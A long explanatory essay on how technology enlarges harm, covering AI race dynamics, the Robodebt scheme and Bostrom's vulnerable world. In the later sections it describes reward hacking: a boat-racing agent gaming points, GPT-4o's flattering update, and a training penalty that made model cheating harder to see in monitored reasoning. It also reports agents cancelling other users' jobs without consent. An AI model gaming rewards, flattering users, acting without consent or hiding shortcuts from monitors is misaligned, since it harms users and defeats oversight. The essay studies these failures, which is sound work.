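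### The physicists who feared a German bomb

Many of the physicists who worked on the first atomic bomb joined a race against Germany, whose progress they could not see. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted mainly by Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might be working on such a weapon. Einstein and Szilard had both fled the Nazis, as had many who later joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb.

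In 1942, the year the Manhattan Project began, the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and gave up control of the research. Germany never got a nuclear reactor working. For about two years, the Allies were racing against a competitor that had largely dropped out. They found convincing evidence of this only in November 1944, when an intelligence team read German physicists' papers in Strasbourg.

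Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, worked on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos because he thought only the threat of an Allied bomb could stop Hitler from using one. He left at the end of 1944, after hearing that the Germans had given up trying to build one. He is the only scientist known to have left the project for reasons of conscience. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), Rotblat recalled asking his colleagues why they stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and a few feared for their careers. Richard Feynman, who also worked at Los Alamos, had joined because of Germany and later reproached himself for not reconsidering when Germany lost.

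Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the laboratory tested the bomb in July. About 70 scientists in Chicago signed Szilard's petition asking the United States not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused publicly stated terms of surrender. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of the year.

Few of the physicists seem to have asked whether their original reason for building the bomb still held. By then they had colleagues, a deadline and an almost finished bomb, which may have kept them working. But this history doesn't prove that they stayed only because the work was already under way. The war with Japan was a serious reason to continue, and Rotblat wrote his account forty years later.

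### Careful developers at the front

Several leading AI companies began with a similar fear of what others might build. OpenAI's founders announced in 2015 that they wanted to develop AI in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole". In its 2018 charter, the company worried about advanced AI "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building such AI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 to build "reliable, interpretable, and steerable AI systems".

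The argument for careful developers to stay at the front assumes that somebody will build advanced AI anyway, so if careful people abstain, careless ones will get there first. A company with the most advanced models can also study dangers that do not appear in weaker ones and set standards for others. There is some evidence that leading companies can set standards. Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework for limiting catastrophic risks from its models, according to a spokesperson quoted in The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published their own.

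A small change to the race model shows both the force of this argument and its danger. Suppose again that µ = 1 and neither team knows anyone's capability, but one team has no enmity and wants only a safe result, while its rival takes no precautions. If the good team insists on complete safety, it always loses, and disaster is certain. Given this rival, its best choice is to cut its safety to one third, which lets it win 22% of races and prevent disaster in 7% of all races.

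Now suppose that both teams want only a safe result, but each wrongly believes the other is reckless. Both cut their safety to one third, and the chance of disaster is 67%. If each had known the other's intentions, both would have taken full precautions and the chance would have been zero. So distrust can produce a dangerous race even between people who don't care who wins.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, attacked this argument when he resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. He wrote that people at Anthropic understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first", because they believed that nobody else would act responsibly. Two senior colleagues who stayed agreed with parts of this, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling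 with our lives'*. Samuel Marks, who leads a research team at Anthropic, said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He considered the risk from present models low, according to Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026).

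In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) blames competition more than any one company. He argues that AI companies all spend too little on safety because "the cost of falling behind is too high". Benton left Anthropic to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems.

Anthropic replied to Coxon that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. It cited its tests for dangerous capabilities and its policy on when to slow development, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. OpenAI did not immediately respond. Executives at both companies have argued that safety and capability do not inherently conflict, because more capable models usually follow their users' intentions better. Nolan notes that the consequences can be worse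 when those models do go wrong, and that both companies had taken steps to pause training after such incidents.

Some journalists quoted by Fortune (2026) objected that Coxon gave no specific evidence of negligence. That is a fair reply to the charge that the companies are irresponsible, but it matters less for his claim about the race, because people still working at Anthropic described their situation in much the same way.

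On 8 October 2026 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, asked safety-minded employees to leave the leading AI companies. In *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (Bengio, 2026), he rejects both the argument that America must beat China and each company's claim that only it can be trusted. In his view, "neither country and none of the companies are prepared to build AI safely". He admits that he once dismissed warnings because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. Bengio has a stake in this, because he runs LawZero, a non-profit that is developing its own safer AI and wants to recruit such employees.

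Bengio's appeal faces the same difficulty as the race itself, because a researcher who leaves alone gives up what influence they had, and the company can hire a replacement. Rotblat's departure did not delay the bomb. Many people with rare skills might slow a company down if they left together, but each would have to trust the others to go. A company that lost its most cautious staff might also become more reckless.

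Of the four grades of intent, "harm known and accepted" comes closest to describing developers who continue despite a risk they consider serious. The fit is imperfect because some sincerely believe that stopping would increase the danger, and if they are right, continuing shows concern. But their competitors can all believe the same about themselves, though at most a few of them can be right.

### Groups of AI agents

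Researchers can give the same task to one AI agent and then to a group, whereas they can't run a company's history twice. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine running on the same model, one as project manager and eight as programmers. In one task they had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and each treatment cost $4,000. The agents knew that a missed case was fatal and had to decide how much safety to give up to save money.

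The teams gave up more than the single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 and 1 for the other two models. On another task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how capable or careful each member is when working alone.

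Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the program and were less likely to test the whole program, to discover that it missed patients, and to try to fix it if they discovered this. Differences in these three behaviours accounted statistically for 84% of the average gap on the sepsis task but explained the news task results much less well. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The best remedy was to give one programmer authority over the safety of the whole program and have the manager write down the safety requirements first. The sepsis agents were all on the same side, so their failures show that a group can neglect safety without competition.

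*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents with more reason to compete. Each agent served a different user, but all the users needed the same limited resource. The paper compared these groups with a single coordinating agent that served everyone, using 77 scenarios in four settings. The groups did worse than the single agent in each setting.

In one setting, agents for 4 to 16 researchers shared a budget for overnight computing that was too small for all their jobs. Groups of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% for the coordinator. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%. A smaller share of agents acted in larger groups. With Sonnet 5, 66% of agents took some action in groups of four, but only 10% did in groups of sixteen. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank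 other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more total value, though the users whose jobs were cancelled would not have welcomed this.

In another setting, patients' agents tried to get urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic. Groups of Opus 5 agents found a place for the urgent patient and rebooked the displaced one in 81% of cases when they could not message each other, but in about 70% when they could. Clear rules about urgent bookings and about acting on information from other callers raised the messaging groups' success rate to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%.

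The clinic result suggests that separate agents can do well if they share good rules. Many of the failures in *Worse Together* came from passivity and confusion, so they are stronger evidence of groups coordinating badly than of competition making agents reckless. A single coordinator also requires somebody to decide whose needs it should put first, a disadvantage that these scores do not measure.

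### What can stop a race

More recent models contradict the conclusion that ignorance is safest. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. A firm that sees its rival rushing ahead can respond, which discourages rushing. If firms can hide new capabilities for a while, restraint becomes harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team chooses its precautions only once, so information about a rival can frighten a team but can't help it enforce a bargain. Real companies make such choices repeatedly, which favours the newer model on this point. Unfortunately, racing tends to promote secrecy, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out.

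Fudenberg and Koh also find that a high enough risk of disaster can stop a race without any agreement between the firms. In their model, a disaster ends both firms' profits. When the risk is low, both firms race, and when it is high, racing no longer pays. At intermediate risk, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Risk can stop a race this way only if firms judge it correctly, and the forecasters' record on AI gives little reason to rely on that.

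Agreements work best if they bind everyone. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies as they go from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they take 18 months and have a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they share a common limit on research, they take 69 months and the chance is about 4%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions taken from a scenario, so the comparison matters more than the figures. If only one company slows down, its rivals slow down only partly, and most of the benefit disappears.

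By July 2026, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for slowing AI development, according to Willison (2026). The signatories, who included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, resemble hockey players asking their league for a helmet rule. On 29 September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord with the White House that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Gan expects that the accord won't slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed. Its audits could still make each step of development safer.

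Sharing research could also slow the race. In Gan's model, if every company published its advances in capability immediately, none could get ahead, so none would gain by rushing. But real companies would publish late and withhold some work, and criminals or hostile states could use the published research.

Companies also race because each one gets all the profit from moving faster but bears only part of the risk. If liability law made them pay for the harm they did to others, they would have more reason to be careful. But no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people, and after human extinction nobody could sue. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has therefore proposed that courts impose extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse.

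Competition can make products safer if buyers can see the difference. In 1997 Euro NCAP, a European crash-testing programme, began to publish safety ratings for cars. Manufacturers complained that no car could earn four stars, but a Volvo did within months. Car buyers were paying to protect themselves and their families. AI customers also have a reason to prefer an assistant that does what they ask and keeps their data private, so companies can profit from that kind of safety. But a customer who pays more for a lower risk of global catastrophe gets only a tiny share of the benefit, and has no rating like Euro NCAP's to show which company's AI is less likely to cause a catastrophe.

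## What new technology adds: scale, speed and permanence

A simple sum shows where technology can make a harm larger:

Total harm = (victims per year × harm to each × years until the practice stops) + whatever nobody can undo

Machines let the same number of staff reach more people, and a more powerful product can hurt each of them more. A technology takes longer to give up once people have built their lives around it, as Collingridge argued. Some effects, such as a death or the extinction of a species, remain after people stop doing what caused them.

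Technology can also lower each term. Instruments can detect a harm earlier, and a substitute can make the harm cheap to stop, as happened with CFCs. Better medicine can repair some injuries that used to be permanent. Whether an invention makes things worse depends on which terms it changes and by how much.

The terms also affect one another, because the faster a harmful practice spreads, the more people it harms during each year of delay in stopping it. Suppose a practice harms 1,000 people in its first year and its use doubles every year. It harms 15,000 people in the first four years and 31,000 in the first five, so the fifth year roughly doubles the total. If use instead grows tenfold every year, the totals are about 1.1 million and 11.1 million.

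### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Robodebt, an Australian programme for recovering overpaid welfare benefits, automated a rough estimate of people's income. Benefits depended on a person's income each fortnight, but the tax office's records often gave only a yearly total. The Australian Computer Society explains that officials estimated fortnightly income by dividing that total by 26.

Suppose a shop worker earns A$13,000 in six months, then loses her job and claims benefits for the next six, correctly reporting no income. Her average income for the year is A$500 a fortnight. By this method, she failed to declare A$500 of income in every fortnight she was on benefits, so she has to repay some of those benefits.

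Officials had used averaging before, but sparingly. According to the overview of the royal commission's report, quoted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), officers reviewed about 20,000 files each year in which the tax records differed most from what the claimant had declared. They checked each file, contacted the claimant and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. They averaged only in limited circumstances, often with the claimant's agreement.

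Robodebt automated income averaging and dropped most of the checks. Claimants now had to disprove a debt that might date back five years, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. If they did not reply, the system averaged their income and raised a debt, sometimes with a 10% penalty. It did the same if they went online and confirmed their yearly total, not knowing how the department would use it. In 2015 trials, only about 40% of people made contact. The designers left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online.

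From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week, equal to the number of reviews it had previously done in a year. It planned to examine 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, and the government expected the whole package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years. But the commission pointed out that the old reviews had probably already recovered most of the overpayments from those years, because officers had picked the most suspicious files. Automation extended the method to hundreds of thousands of cases in which a discrepancy was much weaker evidence of a debt.

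The scheme ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. According to Beach (2026), the judge in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,100 each. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

The size of the scheme made the error easier to notice. By December 2016, three months after the full launch, the media were full of stories about people with plainly wrong debts. An occasional bad estimate among 20,000 individually checked files would hardly have made the news. Automation had shortened the time it took to discover the harm, but stopping it was up to ministers and senior officials. Ministers defended the scheme and attacked its critics, and it continued for almost three more years, although a tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt. By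 late January 2017 the online system had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people. The Australian Government, responding to the commission after a change of governing party, noted that most people were targeted after early 2017.

Recovering overpaid benefits is a legitimate aim, and some early faults came from haste. But government lawyers had warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. The proposal to Cabinet left out this warning and falsely said that officials would not change how they assessed income. The harm counts as known and accepted on the four grades of intent, at least from early 2017. The victims also alleged that particular officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The case was settled, so no court has ruled on that claim.

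Money was the easiest loss to repair, because the government had records of whom it had charged. It paid most refunds in late 2020, according to Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement*. A first settlement added A$112 million, roughly the interest people could have earned on the money they had paid. A second, which the court approved in June 2026, adds as much as A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. People who lost money they did not owe can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750 or ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says the individual payments should begin in mid-2028, about 13 years after the scheme started. Refunds and settlements could cost about A$1.4 billion in total, most of what the government had hoped to save.

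Some of the losses are permanent. The Daily Aus reports that the commission identified at least three suicides that appeared to result from debt notices, and that the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, was "confident that these were not the only tragedies of the kind". The new settlement can compensate people who became mentally ill after someone close to them died this way. Beach wrote that no amount of money could be adequate for the suffering the scheme had caused.

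Technology has since removed much of the need to estimate. Australian employers now report wages to the tax office every payday, so officials can look up what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The law has changed more slowly. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026), a Vietnamese news agency report, says that in November 2026 the government still had not announced when it would publish a draft framework. It also describes an Australian think tank's warning about a tool that sets how much home care older people receive. The tool often underrates their needs, and the staff who use it are not allowed to correct the result.

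### Bostrom's urn of inventions

People cannot undo an invention the way a government can end a debt programme. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck, since people have not been especially careful about what they invent.

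According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, and the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation Bostrom means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

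Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability, and only one of them depends on people who want to destroy.

| Type | What the technology does | Bostrom's illustration | Does it need malice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Lets individuals or small groups cause mass destruction | A nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery | Usually, though some people might act from delusion or curiosity |
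| Type-2a | Gives powerful actors a strong incentive to cause mass destruction | A nuclear first strike that would leave the enemy unable to retaliate | No, because fear of being attacked first is enough |
| Type-2b | Gives a great many people an incentive to do slight damage that adds up | Global warming several times more severe than the real one | No, because money and convenience are enough |
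| Type-0 | Carries a hidden risk that makes catastrophe the default result of discovering it | A physics experiment that turns the Earth into "strange matter" | No, because even well-coordinated people would go ahead, believing the benefits outweighed the costs |

Even Type-1 requires very little malice. Suppose one person in ten million would destroy a city if it were easy. If only a thousand people have the means, probably none of them will do it, but if a hundred million people have the means, we should expect about ten attacks, even though people are no more malicious than before.

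Type-0 is the clearest case of harm that people look for and miss, and the history of nuclear weapons shows how it could happen. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and they were right. In 1954 American scientists calculated that a new hydrogen bomb would yield about 6 megatons, and at most 8. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the reaction. The fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bostrom thinks we were lucky that the scientists made their mistake in the 1954 calculation and not the 1942 one.

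Bostrom leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis is hard to test. Each harmless invention is slight evidence against it, but no number of them could refute it, because the next invention might still be catastrophic. According to a summary of Hanson (2018) in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson is sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable, and worries about relying too much on governance.

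Devastation is also different from dystopia, since a devastated civilisation might recover or die out, but Bostrom's remedy for devastation could lead to dystopia. He argues that a general ability to survive black balls would require far more effective preventive policing and global governance. Against Type-1 inventions, this would mean real-time surveillance of everyone, perhaps in place before anyone had made the invention. People might build such a system with good intentions, and a later government could use it to crush all opposition.

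### A century of change in a decade

Advanced AI could speed up invention. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that it will probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. The world's total research effort now grows by less than 5% a year because it depends on human researchers. The cognitive work that AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the work humans can do. This makes little difference to the total while AI's share is small, but once AI does about as much as all humans together, total research effort will start to grow at something like AI's rate.

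Their estimate of AI's progress combines three trends. Developers have used about 4.5 times as much computing power each year to train leading models. Better algorithms have made training about three times as efficient each year, and improvements after training add perhaps another factor of three. Together these are equivalent to using more than thirty times as much computing power for training each year. The figures are rough. The one for improvements after training comes from an informal estimate by Anthropic, and recent growth in computing power could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.8 times a year.

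To show what such speed would mean, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The first test of an atomic bomb comes less than eight months after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

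Accelerating technology is dangerous because some things, including human thought, do not speed up with it. If everything accelerated equally, history would take the same course in less time. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the mismatch to living through the last century's technological changes while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions can also be slowed by fixed schedules. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it had to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

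Faster technological change could make a mistake affect more people, harm each of them more, and spread further before it is corrected. A single AI model can serve hundreds of millions of people, so a flaw in it reaches all of them. The harm to each person grows as people hand over more serious decisions, such as whom to treat or arrest. Correcting a harmful practice might still take as many years as it does now, but the practice could spread much further each year. Australia has not passed the law on automated decisions that the Robodebt commission recommended three and a half years ago. If technology changed ten times as fast, that period would contain about 35 years of change at the usual speed.

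Permanent losses could also become more common. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect decisions about new weapons, the rights of digital beings and the ownership of resources in space to come in quick succession, and many would be hard to reverse. Institutions usually learn by trial and error, but people would have little time for that.

Rapid progress could also bring cures, great wealth and better tools for making decisions, and AI advisers might help governments keep up. MacAskill and Moorhouse do not claim that rapid progress would be worse overall than slow progress. They expect it to be uneven, with mathematics and computer science moving fastest because research in those fields doesn't have to wait for slow experiments. AI's results in mathematics in 2026 fit that prediction, but they are weak evidence of how fast medicine or manufacturing will change.

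### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish the invention of new AI methods, the development of products that use them, and the adoption of those products, each of which has its own speed limits. A better model changes little until companies build useful products with it and people reorganise their work around them. These delays give society time to adapt. In the world they describe, people and organisations keep control of AI, and controlling it makes up a growing part of human work.

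They expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a sepsis prediction tool made by the medical records company Epic. It did well in the company's own tests, but missed two-thirds of cases when researchers checked it at a hospital. Such failures give hospitals good reason to be cautious, but hundreds of American hospitals were already using the tool when those researchers published their results.

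By November 2026, after a year and a half of rapid progress in AI, Narayanan and Kapoor still held the core of this view. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than its capabilities will. AI might discover drugs much faster, for example, but clinical trials would still take years. They want institutions to reform and remove some of these obstacles so that the benefits arrive sooner, and they criticise people who resist self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers.

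Kapoor and colleagues also question whether AI can soon take over AI research. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast depends on AI that can meaningfully replace human researchers. This result counts against such AI arriving very soon, though it may not hold for the next generation of models.

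Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, which means being able to withstand harm and recover from it, whatever its cause. Making AI systems pursue the right goals is only one part of the protection they recommend, because they expect powerful models to be widely available, including to people who would misuse them. Backups and emergency services reduce the harm to each person, while courts and a free press help end it sooner. These defences don't require anyone to predict a particular disaster, which is a great advantage because people forecast AI so badly. Narayanan and Kapoor add that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology, for instance by increasing inequality.

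Both sides agree that institutions change slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor think this delays the effects of technology, while MacAskill and Moorhouse think it delays society's response to effects that have already arrived. Each side can be right about different technologies. A new medical device can't hurt many patients until hospitals buy it. But a small group with an engineered virus would not need any institution to adopt it, and an AI company can change a product that millions already use without waiting for anyone else.

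Institutions can also be quick to adopt a technology and slow to give it up. In February 2015 a minister approved further work on Robodebt, and a proposal was ready for the budget process eleven days later. Ending the scheme took almost three years after its faults became public. An organisation has a reason to hurry when automation saves it money, but admitting a mistake can cost it money and damage its leaders' reputations. The slow pace of human change therefore offers less protection against uses of AI that benefit whoever is in charge.

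Resilience also has limits, because it works best when victims can make themselves heard and enough of society survives to help them. The Robodebt victims had newspapers, lawyers and eventually a royal commission to take up their case, but a digital mind that nobody recognised as a mind would have none of these. No society could recover from a Type-0 accident that destroyed the planet.

Still, technology has so far been very good for people. Bostrom calls its cumulative effect "overwhelmingly positive", and points to the growth in income, living standards and life expectancy over the last two centuries. In 1800 about four in ten children died before five, compared with fewer than one in twenty today. Vaccination ended smallpox, which had killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century alone. These gains came despite leaded petrol, industrial warfare and the other harms that technology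 enlarged, so anyone who expects the next technologies to do more harm than good needs a reason to think they will be different.

One possible reason is that a single irreversible disaster could outweigh centuries of gains, and a good average is weak evidence about how likely such a disaster is. Nobody would be left to write the history of a world destroyed by a technology it invented, so any history we have must come from a world that survived. The record also looks much worse if it includes farmed animals.

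## AI systems that pursue what was rewarded instead of what was meant

Midgley's refrigerant cooled food as he intended, and the harm was a side effect. A machine that learns can also fail by becoming very good at something its makers never wanted.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960) gave an early warning that machines might pursue what was rewarded instead of what was meant. After 10 to 20 hours of practice, draughts programs of the time could beat the people who wrote them, sometimes with tactics their programmers had not foreseen. Wiener expected armies to use learning machines to decide when to launch missiles. Such a machine could not practise on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might choose a strategy that counted as a win under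 those rules but led to the country's destruction.

Wiener also imagined a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum output. The owner goes bankrupt, with a huge stock of bottles nobody will buy, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener advised people to make sure that the purpose they put into a machine "is the purpose which we really desire". His advice was for machines that act so fast and irrevocably that people lack the information to step in before the action is complete.

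### How a reward stands in for a purpose

Developers train a modern language model rather than writing a purpose into it directly. They first train it to predict text, then to imitate good answers written by people or other models. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next stage, reinforcement learning. The developers give the model a prompt, and the model writes several responses. A scoring system rates each one, and the training program adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely and the others less likely.

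For a mathematics problem or a piece of software, the score can come from an automatic check. Conversation is harder to score, because people can't read and rate every answer a model writes during training. Developers therefore train a second system, a reward model, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Naru News' *What is a reward model in AI?* reports that in a 2022 OpenAI study, two hired raters chose the same answer only about 73% of the time, and the reward model predicted people's choices about 70% of the time. People tend to prefer longer answers and answers that agree with them, and a reward model can learn these preferences too.

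Every such score is a measurable proxy for what the developers want, and training responds only to the score. If flattery scores as high as good advice, or a trick scores as high as a working program, training reinforces the flattery or the trick just as strongly. Researchers call the resulting behavior reward hacking or reward gaming.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed that an agent seeking points would also finish the race. Instead, it circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into others and never finished, but it scored on average 20% more than human players. AI companies have therefore known about the general problem for at least ten years, but they often can't foresee the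 form it will take in a new system.

### The arithmetic of choosing by a proxy

Suppose each option has a true value V, and we can see only a measured score M, which is the true value plus an error E:

M = V + E

Let V and E be independent and normally distributed (following the usual bell curve), both with an average of zero. For an option with a score of m, the expected true value is

m × (variance of V) / (variance of V + variance of E)

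If the variances are equal, this is m/2. A high-scoring option probably scored well partly because it was good and partly because it was lucky, and since V and E vary equally, each contributes half of the score on average.

If a system picks the option with the highest score M from 1,000, and true value V and error E each have a standard deviation of 1, then M has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score averages about 3.24 × √2 = 4.58. Half of that, 2.29, is true value and the other half is error, so the score makes the gain look twice as large as it is. Choosing directly by V would gain 3.24 on average, so choosing by M still delivers about 71% of what a perfect measure would.

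The result is very different if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning extreme errors are rare but much more common than in a bell curve. If errors follow a Cauchy distribution, for example, half of them lie between −1 and 1, but about one in 300 is above 100. The table shows the average true value of the winning option.

| Number of options | Perfect measure | Proxy with normal errors | Proxy with Cauchy errors |
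|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | about 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 0.006 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 3.44 | 0.000006 |

With normal errors, a very high score most likely comes from a fairly high value combined with a fairly high error. With Cauchy errors, it is far more likely to come from a single enormous error, so the option with the largest error nearly always wins, and its true value is no better than that of an option picked at random. Picking the top scorer from a few options therefore helps a little, but picking from many removes the gain. The winning score still rises as options are added, typically reaching about 460 among 1,000 options, so anyone who watched only the score would think the search was going very well.

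Developers usually limit this by penalising a model for moving too far from its earlier version. Thomas Kwa and colleagues proved in 2024 that such a penalty may fail if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are relatively common. But the several reward models they examined had errors consistent with light tails, so the worst case in the table is not necessarily typical. It better describes situations where a few of the possible actions can break the measurement itself, for example by altering the program that awards the points.

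The model also leaves out how pursuing a high score can do harm. Independent errors can erase the whole gain, but on average they can't make the winner worse than a random choice. Harm occurs only when whatever raises the score is itself bad, as when unsold bottles cost money. Flattery, for example, can raise a chatbot's ratings and also hurt the person who gives them.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

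In April 2025 about 500 million people used OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, each week. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, to make its default personality feel more intuitive and effective. The update combined changes meant to make better use of users' feedback, the chatbot's memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers.

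User ratings were a reasonable signal, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Each change had also looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. But the company now believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests generally gave good results, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But the user trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward, so it could hardly show where users approved of responses that didn't benefit them. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of excessive flattery for some time, but the company's release checks didn't include a test for it. OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' impressions and released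 the new version.

The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version praised users too much, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says it endorsed harmful statements. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives examples, including the new version's reply to someone pretending to have an eating disorder.

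By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI did not estimate in either of its accounts how many people acted on the bad advice.

Of the four grades of intent, this was mostly harm that people looked for and missed. The testers' remark was a warning, but it was vague and did not mention flattery. OpenAI also admits that it had not fully recognised how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. It has since added tests for flattery and promised to hold back a release based on testers' judgement, even when the numbers look good.

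### A penalty that made cheating harder to see

Penalising a model for cheating, the obvious remedy, can go wrong. Modern models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check it for signs of bad behaviour, mostly with the help of other AI systems. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning as well.

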